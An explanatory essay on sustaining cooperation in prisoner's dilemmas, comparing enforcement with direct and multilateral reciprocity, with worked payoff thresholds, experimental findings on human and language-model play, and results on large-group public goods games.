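# Enforcement and multilateral reciprocity as ways to sustain cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas

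## The prisoner's dilemma and two ways to make cooperation last

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, although all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two robbers in separate cells. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this history.

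Many real situations have this structure. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each is better off keeping its own whatever the other does, so the barriers stay.

Cooperation can last in a prisoner's dilemma for two reasons. Someone may change the payoffs, for example by fining defectors. Or players who expect to meet again may make their future cooperation depend on how the others behave now.

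### Two running examples

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand their cap over (cooperate) or keep it (defect). These values give the following payoffs, with Bill's first.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
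|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in a two-player game of this kind are T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (2); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Most authors also require R to exceed the average of T and S, which is 1.5 here. Otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

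If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If she keeps it, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. He gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so defection *dominates* cooperation, and the same holds for Rose. They therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Bill needs to know only his own payoffs to reach this conclusion, so the argument doesn't depend on Rose's character or on what he believes about her.

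"Cooperate" refers only to what is good for the players. In one of Axelrod's examples, two firms cooperate by keeping their prices high, which benefits both firms at their customers' expense.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to many players. Each of n players can put money into a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. For example, if n = 3, r = 1.5 and each player has 1 to contribute or keep, a contribution of 1 becomes 1.5 in the pot and returns 0.5 to each player, including the contributor. Contributing therefore leaves the player 0.5 worse off but the group as a whole 0.5 better off.

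| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In every row, a player ends with 0.5 more by keeping their money than by contributing it. If all three keep their money for that reason, each ends with 1, whereas each would end with 1.5 if all contributed. The dilemma exists only when r is between 1 and n. If r is below 1, contributions reduce the group's total money, and if r is above n, each contributor gets back more than they put in.

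### Rounds, discounting, monitoring and equilibrium

A *round* is one play of the game. When the same players play more rounds, their actions in one round can affect what they earn in later ones. How much this matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which can be read as either the weight a player gives the next round relative to the present one or the probability that there is a next round. If δ is read as a probability, a relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and two at δ = 0.5. A payoff of 2 per round is then worth 20 in total at δ = 0.9 and 4 at δ = 0.5.

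*Monitoring* means what each participant can observe of the others' actions, and how accurately. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory of large groups, distinguishes three cases. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees every action. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same signal, which may be a poor one. For example, the level of pollution in a shared water source shows that somebody is polluting, but perhaps little about who. Under private monitoring, participants see different things. For example, a trader may know exactly how her own partners treated her but nothing about how they treated anyone else.

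A *strategy* is a full plan of what to do after anything that might happen. A set of strategies forms a *Nash equilibrium* when no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In a single round of the cap game, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. When the game is repeated, a stricter concept becomes useful. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach. This excludes bluffs, so Bill can ignore any threat that Rose would not want to carry out when the time came.

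### Changing the payoffs, or changing the future

*Enforcement* is a rule or agent that directly changes the payoff of an action. With a fine of 1.5 on keeping one's cap, Bill's payoff from defecting drops from 3 to 1.5 if Rose cooperates, and from 1 to −0.5 if she does not. His payoffs from cooperating are still 2 and 0, so cooperating is now better for him in both cases. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect, as would any fine above 0.5 in the public goods game. Enforcement works even if Bill and Rose are strangers who will never meet again.

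Fines are one way to enforce cooperation, and contracts and mediators are two others. A *contract* is an agreement that binds the players once they accept it and transfers payoff between them based on their actions. A *mediator* is a third party that acts for every player who delegates to it, following a published plan.

*Reciprocity* leaves the payoff table unchanged. Suppose that Bill and Rose face the same exchange every week, that δ is 0.9, and that Rose plays *grim trigger*, which means she cooperates until Bill defects and then defects in every later round. If Bill keeps his cap this week, he gains 1. From next week on he gets 1 per round instead of 2, and he can expect nine more rounds, so he can expect to lose 9. He therefore does better to cooperate, even though nobody fines him for defecting and defection still dominates in any single week.

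That example is *direct reciprocity*, in which players treat a partner as that partner has treated them. Under *indirect reciprocity*, they respond to how the partner has treated others, which they learn from records or reputation. Indirect reciprocity is desirable, according to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, because concern for reputation can lead people to cooperate even with those they are unlikely to meet again. *Multilateral reciprocity* is the broader term for any arrangement in which a player who defects loses the cooperation of several participants, not only the victim's. For example, an eBay seller who cheats one buyer may lose sales because other buyers read the bad rating, or all the members of a group may stop contributing to a common pot when one of them stops.

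A large enough fine makes cooperation the only sensible choice, whereas repetition only makes it possible. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Wolitzky notes that the standard results assume that the players coordinate on the equilibrium they want. This is a large assumption for people who already distrust each other.

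The argument for enforcement is much older than the one for multilateral reciprocity. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that people will not keep their covenants without a visible power that they fear, and that the punishment had to be "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach of their covenant". In the cap game that benefit is 1, so Hobbes's condition is the same as the requirement that the fine exceed 1. Hobbes concluded that people needed a sovereign.

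The case for reciprocity took shape in the twentieth century. John Nash described grim trigger in comments on Flood's 1952 report of the RAND experiment, and observed that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers modelled how natural selection can work against individuals who take help and do not return it. His cases included cleaning symbioses and the warning cries of birds. Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), argued from a model and a computer tournament that reciprocity can get started among defectors, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once it is common. In his 1984 book, Axelrod responded directly to Hobbes by asking when cooperation will emerge among egoists without a central authority.

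### Where the line blurs

Reciprocity also works by threat. Rose's refusal to trade hurts Bill just as a fine would, and Wolitzky calls such cooperation "informal enforcement". McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, go further and call an ordinary player who picks the right strategy an "enforcer". One such strategy is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Over a long game, it keeps the two players' payoffs equal, so a selfish partner can raise their own score only by raising both. In simulations, a partner who learned from experience soon began to cooperate with tit for tat, whereas the best reply to most fixed strategies is always to defect.

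An arrangement is reciprocity if its threat could still be carried out when players can only cooperate, defect or decline to play. Grim trigger, tit for tat and boycotts meet this test. Fines, seizures and binding contracts do not, so they count as enforcement.

By this test, *peer punishment*, in which a participant pays a cost to reduce another's payoff, is enforcement even without an official. A contributor in the public goods game who can spend her own money to destroy some of a free rider's has an option that the original game lacks. She also has a reason not to use it, since she benefits from the discipline whether or not she pays for it. Someone who cooperates but leaves this cost to others is a *second-order free rider*. Researchers disagree about how much human cooperation depends on peer punishment. Wolitzky contrasts Fehr and Gächter, who argue that it is important, with Baumard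 and Guala, who suggest that people mostly just avoid those who cheat.

The harder difficulty is that judges and police officers have interests of their own, and punishing takes effort. Their reason to punish may be the prospect of continued support from the people they protect, which is also a form of reciprocity. Wolitzky asks whether formal and informal enforcement are really distinct, or whether all of society is playing one large repeated game. The second view is hard to refute in theory, but it is of little help to someone deciding whether to set up a court. For that decision, it is more useful to ask what happens to the defector. If a *specialised enforcer*, whose role is to punish and who takes no part in ordinary production or exchange, confiscates the defector's goods, that is enforcement, whatever the enforcer's motive.

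We can classify courts that cannot confiscate anything by asking the same question. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), whose model Wolitzky describes, imagine a seller with two buyers who cannot talk to each other. Losing both buyers would deter the seller from cheating, but losing only one would not. An institution that collects the buyers' reports and publishes a ruling lets them boycott the seller together. Although it resembles a court, the only punishment is the buyers' refusal to trade, so this is multilateral reciprocity, with the institution supplying information.

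### The facts that decide the choice

To deter defection, a fine or a future loss has to exceed the gain from defecting, which is 1 in the cap game and 0.5 in the public goods game. Reciprocity is limited by the value of the relationship at stake, while enforcement may not be. If a relationship is worth 9 to Bill, the threat of losing it cannot deter him on the one occasion when he could gain 10 by cheating.

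With r fixed, the gain from defecting rises with group size. At r = 1.5, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of three but only 0.05 in a group of thirty, so the gain from defecting nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.95. Larger groups also make it harder for members to know what each of the others has done, and this accounts for much of the difficulty of cooperating in them. Wolitzky points out that under perfect monitoring, the discount factor that cooperation requires need not rise with the number of players.

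When the game ends matters far more for reciprocity than for enforcement. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before either, and Axelrod extends this argument back to defection in the first round. A fine, however, deters defection as well in the last round as in any other.

Both remedies depend on monitoring. An enforcer who catches half of all defections must set the fine above 2 in the cap game to have the same effect as a fine above 1 with certain detection. Under reciprocity, the participants themselves must detect defections quickly. In an essay adapted from *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod argues that arms-control agreements can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they accumulate. Axelrod (2000) also warns in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that under grim trigger, one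 mistaken belief that the other player defected ends cooperation for good.

Punishment can also reduce *welfare*, which means the participants' total payoff after all losses, including those from punishing and being punished. In the public goods game, full cooperation yields 4.5 in total and full defection yields 3, so punishment that uses up more than 1.5 per round leaves the group worse off than if everyone had defected. Reciprocity needs no separate budget, but in the cap game Bill and Rose lose the 2 they could have gained together in each round of retaliation.

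Finally, enforcement needs someone who can bind the participants, or a way for them to bind themselves. Citizens of a working state usually have this. Governments dealing with one another mostly do not, and neither do two traders whose contract no court will enforce. They can still reciprocate, because each can stop cooperating without anyone's permission, just as Rose can stop handing over her cap.

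## Testing whether two parties who keep meeting can cooperate without enforcement

Bill and Rose can keep exchanging caps every week without a fine if they value future exchanges enough. How much they must value them depends on the payoffs.

### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose Rose plays grim trigger. If Bill always cooperates, he gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If he defects now, he gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

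δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the cap game, the minimum δ is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.4, Bill gains 1 by defecting and can expect to lose only 0.67 later, so he defects. Rose's threat is credible because once both are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. It is also the harshest threat available to Rose, so gentler forms of reciprocity cannot sustain mutual cooperation where grim trigger fails.

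Cooperation is only one of many equilibria above the threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) state the general result, known as the *folk theorem*, in their survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. If players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure on their own. In the cap game, a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so the equilibria include unequal arrangements as well as permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, Bill can keep his cap every third week while Rose always hands hers over, so that he averages 2.33 and she averages 1.33. Rose accepts this if refusing would lead both to defect for good, because she would then get only 1 per round.

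A known last round removes the cooperative equilibria. Both parties will defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If the relationship instead ends after each weekly round with probability 0.1, the parties never know in advance that a round will be the last, so this reasoning has no starting point.

### Tit for tat in Axelrod's tournaments

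The threshold doesn't determine how a player should act against someone whose strategy is unknown. Axelrod studied this by inviting people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In the first tournament, which had 14 entries, each pair of programs played 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Tit for tat was the simplest entry and won. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, as Axelrod recounts on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*.

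The best single predictor of a program's score was whether it was "nice", meaning that it never defected first. Grim trigger is nice, but it came 7th in the first tournament and 52nd in the second, where it was the worst of the 39 nice entries. Axelrod attributes this to programs that defected occasionally to test whether they would be punished. Tit for tat punished such a defection once and then resumed cooperation as soon as the other program did. Grim trigger never cooperated again, and the other program usually stopped cooperating too, so both scored badly. A threat of permanent retaliation deters only players who know about it, and grim trigger could not announce its threat in advance.

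Tit for tat can require more patience than grim trigger, because a partner may gain by alternating between defection and cooperation. To deter this too, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S). In the cap game this threshold is 1/2, the same as for grim trigger, so tit for tat deters a selfish partner just as easily even though it is milder.

The results also depend on who enters. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries, whose winning design relied on a team of programs rather than on reciprocity.

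### What mistakes do, and two repairs

Tit for tat does badly when both players use it and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose Bill forgets his cap one week. The next week Rose retaliates by keeping hers, while Bill, who is copying her last move, brings his. The week after that, Bill retaliates. They take turns exploiting each other until one of them makes another mistake.

If the player who was due to defect cooperates by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation. If the player who was due to cooperate defects by mistake, they fall into mutual defection, and a further mistake by either of them starts the alternation again. When mistakes are equally likely in every situation, the pair spends a quarter of a long game cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter of it in mutual defection. An alternating player averages 1.5, so the overall average is

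1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.5.

Each player therefore loses half of the gain from cooperation. Making mistakes rarer only delays the loss. If each player errs on 1% of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a ten-round relationship will usually end before a mistake happens, but a very long one will not.

*Generous tit for tat* also cooperates after cooperation, but it forgives each defection with some probability q. At q = 1/3, a single mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before someone forgives, and with errors on 1% of moves each player averages about 1.97. If q is too high, a partner can gain by always defecting. After the first round, such a partner gets 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise. In the cap game, always defecting beats cooperating once q exceeds 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 0.44 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 0.5, so players close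 to the threshold can forgive almost no defections without being exploited.

*Win-stay lose-shift*, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 2) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). When Bill forgets his cap, he gets 3, so he keeps it again the next week. Rose gets 0 and switches to keeping hers. Both now get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. Each player again averages about 1.97 with errors on 1% of moves. A partner who always defects gets 3 and 1 in alternate rounds. This averages 2, the same as cooperation, but the 3 comes first, so in the cap game always defecting against win-stay lose-shift does slightly better than cooperating at any δ below 1. The strategy can deter patient players only where T + P is less than 2R.

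People also become more forgiving when mistakes are possible. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which each choice had a 1 in 8 chance of being reversed. Cooperative strategies that delayed retaliation or later forgave accounted for 74% of behaviour, compared with 47% without errors. Tit for tat became less common, and many people waited for two or three defections before retaliating.

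### How people play as the future gets longer

Early experiments, in which each participant played only one repeated game, found that δ had little effect on cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 later studies, in which people played many repeated games and changed partners between games. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round if payoffs were somewhat more favourable to cooperation than in the cap game.

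| δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

As people gain experience, they cooperate less if they can expect few more rounds together and more if they can expect many. A pilot in which people play once would miss most of this effect.

Across the experiments, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. Conditions that make cooperation a possible equilibrium therefore help, but about half of participants still defected under them. Even at δ = 0.9, the cooperation rate ranged from 30% to 87% depending on the payoffs.

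One reason is that people are unsure what their partner will do. Grim trigger is a good reply to grim trigger, but it costs Rose 1 in the first round if Bill turns out to be someone who always defects. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely. She then does better to play grim trigger only if

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 2/3 in the cap game. Game theorists then call cooperation *risk dominant*. More generally, the confidence she needs falls quickly as δ rises.

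| δ in the cap game | How likely Rose must think it that Bill plays grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

This stricter condition predicts behaviour somewhat better. By the fifteenth game, 63% of participants cooperated in the first round if cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 20% if it was not. Cooperation rates were high only when the condition was met by a wide margin.

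When people can see each other's moves, most of them play tit for tat, play grim trigger or always defect. In an experiment by Dreber and colleagues with payoffs equivalent to the cap game's and δ = 0.75, an estimated 40% of participants played tit for tat, 30% always defected and 21% played grim trigger. These shares are rough because the experiment had only 22 participants.

The survey found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, gender or economic training predicts who will cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. But people whose last partner opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation with their next partner. Encouraging cooperation at the start and giving the parties a long horizon is therefore more useful to a designer than trying to select cooperative people.

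People also respond to a known ending, though less than the theory predicts, since they do not defect from the first round. In experiments with a fixed number of rounds, cooperation always fell close to zero in the last round, but it did not in games with a random ending.

### How language models play

Large language models can play the same games through written prompts. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. The models rarely defected first and were at least as cooperative as typical human players. By contrast, GPT-4 defected for good after a single defection by its partner, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

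A high cooperation rate doesn't show that a model is practising reciprocity, because a model that always cooperates would also have a high rate. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and neutral labels for the moves. They then varied the probability δ that the game would continue (0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5), and separately had the models play games of exactly ten rounds.

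| Model | Strategy at first | Response to a lower δ | Known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver: defects only after being exploited | None | Cooperates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Close to win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates less in the first round and after mutual cooperation | Cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | Irregular | Cooperates |
| GPT-5 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates less after exploiting its partner or after mutual defection | Defects |
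| Llama 3.3 70B | A form of generous tit for tat | Grim trigger at every stated δ | Cooperates |

Claude's strategy has the same weakness as win-stay lose-shift. A partner who always defects alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, which average 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, constant defection is slightly more profitable whenever the game might end. Claude's strategy still won 12 of 15 tournaments among these five models because none of the others tried to exploit it.

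The weak response to δ is a more serious problem for a designer, because δ is what makes cooperation rational. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which models cooperated often, but their cooperation rates hardly changed with δ or the reward for cooperating. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time even when told that their opponent would keep changing, compared with 28.5% for people. Such models may cooperate where theory predicts defection, but evidently not because of the threat of losing a partner.

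Small changes in the instructions had a larger effect. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o began to defect always or almost always. A patient player with that goal has good reason to cooperate with a reciprocator, so the models seem to have treated the sentence as an instruction to be selfish in the current round. An operator who tells an agent to get the best deal might cause it to defect by accident.

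Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves both thresholds unchanged, and one experiment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found that people cooperated equally often whether the payoffs were in cents or dollars. Scale did affect the language models tested in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). Han, Huynh and colleagues ran 10,000 ten-round games with five commercial models, each playing against a copy of itself. They multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the scales, and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied least, from 37% to 45%. The same change in scale often raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others, so an average over models would hide much of the effect.

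The same experiment gave each agent a one-line personality. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. The researchers could not explain this, but it means that telling an agent to be cooperative may not make it cooperate more, so people still need to observe how it plays.

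Memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each one, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, 92% with two and only 21% with eighty. Mistral-7B fell from 97% with two rounds to 85% with eighty, while the other five models stayed at or very near 100%. Declines were more common in the other three games tested, and across all four, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

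Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to what the record contains rather than to its length. In a related game about trust, they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially. They think old retaliations that stay in view prompt new ones, much as one mistake keeps two tit-for-tat players feuding. They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then rose from 85% to 100%.

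A designer also cannot assume that a new model will play like its predecessor. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI models the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in a known last round, whereas the newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then always defected. Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept cooperating to the end in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games.

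### A test before relying on reciprocity

Suppose two farms can lend each other machinery every season, with payoffs T = 9, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0, and a 75% chance that both will still be farming next season. A designer can check in four steps whether reciprocity is likely to be enough.

1. Compare δ with both thresholds. Here they are 4/6 = 0.67 for equilibrium and 7/9 = 0.78 for risk dominance, so cooperation is possible at 0.75 but fragile. Each farmer would have to be at least 60% confident that the other will reciprocate. If δ were below 0.67, the farms would need enforcement or different payoffs.
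2. Look for ways to raise δ. Splitting one large exchange into many small ones can do this. If the farms lent machinery monthly, with payoffs in the same proportions and a 90% chance of another month, the confidence required would fall to 18%. A contract that renews by default is also safer than one with a fixed final date.
3. Introduce one deliberate defection in a trial and count the rounds until both sides cooperate again. The parties should agree beforehand how they will treat an apparent mistake, since a threat or an offer of forgiveness works best when the other side knows about it.
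4. If the parties are AI agents, repeat the trial with the exact models and instructions that they will use. Vary the stated chance of another round, the units of the payoffs and the length of the visible history, and include a partner that always defects. An agent that keeps cooperating with that partner is easy to exploit, however well it does against a copy of itself.

Once the arrangement is running, the pattern of defections helps to identify what has gone wrong. If the two sides take turns defecting after a single incident, they are probably caught in a tit-for-tat feud, which either side can end by letting a defection pass. If both defect continuously after one incident, at least one may be playing grim trigger, and a single conciliatory move will not be enough. If defections cluster shortly before an expiry date, the approaching end is probably the cause. Forgiveness will not help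 in that case, and the parties need either to extend the relationship before its last rounds or to back those rounds with a fine or a deposit.

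## Testing whether reciprocity can hold a whole group together

If one of two farms stops lending its machinery, the other can stop lending too, and no third farm suffers. When a group pays for something in common, members who stop paying to punish one person also hurt everyone else. David Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the rest. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) open *Repeated Games with Many Players* with this passage and work out how far Hume was right.

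In a public goods game with three players, if one keeps their money, a contributor can retaliate only by no longer contributing. That costs the free rider 0.5, but it also costs the other contributor 0.5, who may then retaliate in turn.

### The threshold for a group

Suppose every player uses a group version of grim trigger, contributing until somebody fails to and then keeping their money for good. While everyone contributes, each player gets r per round. A player who defects gets 1 + r(n − 1)/n once and 1 in every later round. Defecting therefore gains 1 − r/n now and loses r − 1 in each later round, so contributing is at least as good when

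δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

With r = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 for two players, 0.50 for three and 0.63 for ten. It approaches 1/r, or 0.67, as the group grows, but never goes higher because a defector can save at most one contribution and always loses 0.5 per round afterwards.

This calculation holds r fixed, so each player's return from a contribution shrinks as the group grows. For some goods, the return doesn't shrink. A flood wall, for example, can protect each house equally well no matter how many houses stand behind it. If a contribution of 1 always returns 0.5 to every player, r equals n/2 and the threshold becomes 1/(n − 1).

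| Players | Threshold for δ if r = 1.5 | Threshold for δ if each contribution returns 0.5 to every player |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Group size alone is therefore no obstacle to cooperation when everyone sees every action. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) likewise cites standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need less patience.

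### Confidence in the other members

The threshold assumes that everyone plays grim trigger. Suppose instead that Rose thinks each other player will independently do so with probability p and will otherwise always defect. Contributing lowers her first-round payoff by 1 − r/n and raises her later payoffs only if all n − 1 others play grim trigger, which has probability p<sup>n−1</sup>. With r = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, she needs p to be at least 33% in a group of three, 83% in a group of ten and 98% in a group of a hundred. If each contribution instead returns 0.5 to every player, p must still be at least 62% in a group of ten and 93% in a group of a hundred, although the threshold for δ is close to zero.

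Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested whether this uncertainty reduces cooperation. They had people play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, and set the payoffs so that the threshold for δ didn't change with group size. One version of the game had payoffs equivalent to the cap game's, another made defection more tempting, and a third made lone cooperation more costly. Each game lasted a minute on average, and players could change their action at any moment. They could see what share of the group was cooperating, but not who was defecting.

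Cooperation averaged 57% in pairs and fell steadily with group size, to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but larger groups did not. Groups of four or more almost never reached full cooperation, even though patience was far above the threshold in every game. A designer who checks only the threshold would therefore expect far too much cooperation from a group of six.

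Talking may help, since Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe a similar experiment by Boczoń and colleagues, with groups of two, four and ten, in which communication improved coordination. Letting people start small did not help. When participants could choose any level of cooperation between none and full, which should have let them build trust gradually, cooperation was much lower because too few players were willing to raise their level first.

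### What errors do to collective punishment

If each player fails to contribute by mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that at least one of n players does so in a given round is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>. This is 3% for three players, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. A group of a hundred playing grim trigger will therefore probably lose cooperation in the first round.

Errors also weaken the threat to end cooperation. In a group of a hundred, there is only a 37% chance that none of the other 99 players errs in a round, so an error would usually have ended cooperation even without the defection. If cooperation would have survived the round, the defector still loses little, because another error would probably have ended it soon. With r = 1.5, a defector gains about 0.97 and loses at most 0.28 in expected later payoffs, so grim trigger fails at any discount factor.

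The obvious remedy is for the group to tolerate up to k missing contributions in a round and stop contributing only when more are missing. The table shows the average number of rounds that the relationship must last, 1/(1 − δ), when r = 1.5 and the group chooses k to minimize this number.

| Players | Rounds needed without errors | Rounds needed with 1% errors | Missing contributions tolerated (k) |
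|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 87 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | about 250 million | 30 |

In a group of a thousand, about ten contributions go missing by accident in every round. If the group's limit on missing contributions is close to ten, accidents soon end cooperation. If the limit is thirty, accidents almost never end it, but one player's contribution also almost never affects whether cooperation continues, so only an enormous future loss can deter a player from withholding it.

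Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the problem is general. When punishments fall on everyone together, 1/(1 − δ) must grow almost exponentially with the number of players, however accurately the group can observe its members. They regard this as an impossibility result for groups of any reasonable size, so Hume was right to doubt that the threat of abandoning the whole project could sustain cooperation in a large group.

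Groups can do far better if they can identify the defector. Players' patience must then grow at least as fast as the number of players divided by the amount of information the group gets each round. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this information by *channel capacity*, the most that one round's signal can reveal about what each player did. A signal that shows only whether everyone contributed carries at most one bit, whatever the size of the group. Without errors, one bit is enough to sustain cooperation among any number of players. With errors and a fixed δ, the information needed grows in proportion to the size of the group.

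Random audits come close to the best possible use of limited information. If a group of a thousand checks ten members per round, each member is checked once every hundred rounds on average, so the relationship must last much longer than that. This is demanding but not absurd, and auditing more members per round reduces the required length. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation requires a minimum level of patience, but to prove that audits are enough, they assume somewhat more patience, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

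Reciprocity alone can sometimes punish only the defector, even when nobody can leave the group, provided the others know who failed to contribute. Suppose Bill fails to contribute in the group of three. In the next round he contributes alone, while the other two keep their money. Bill gets 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the others get 1.5 each, as they would under full cooperation. If they wait until he has done this before they contribute again, refusing only postpones his loss. The arrangement works when δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for grim trigger. A mistake still costs each innocent player 0.5 in that round, but the punishment costs them nothing more.

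In practice, large groups often add their own penalties. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers that monitors its members' sales. A producer who breaks the rules may face a search, a fine or even the seizure of the farm. Members do not seem to comply out of fear of a general price war.

Some members may also defect on purpose, whatever the incentives. If 1% of people do this, a randomly chosen group of a hundred has a 63% chance of including at least one. In a separate paper on such "bad apples", Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if the group cannot punish these people without punishing everyone else as severely, the remaining members do better by defecting too.

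### Whether reciprocity can spread on its own

So far the members have been able to agree on a strategy in advance. Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*, asked whether reciprocity could evolve without such an agreement. In their model, individuals form groups of n at random, each group plays a repeated dilemma, and the more successful strategies become more common. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round, and afterwards only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. Nobody can leave a group or expel another member.

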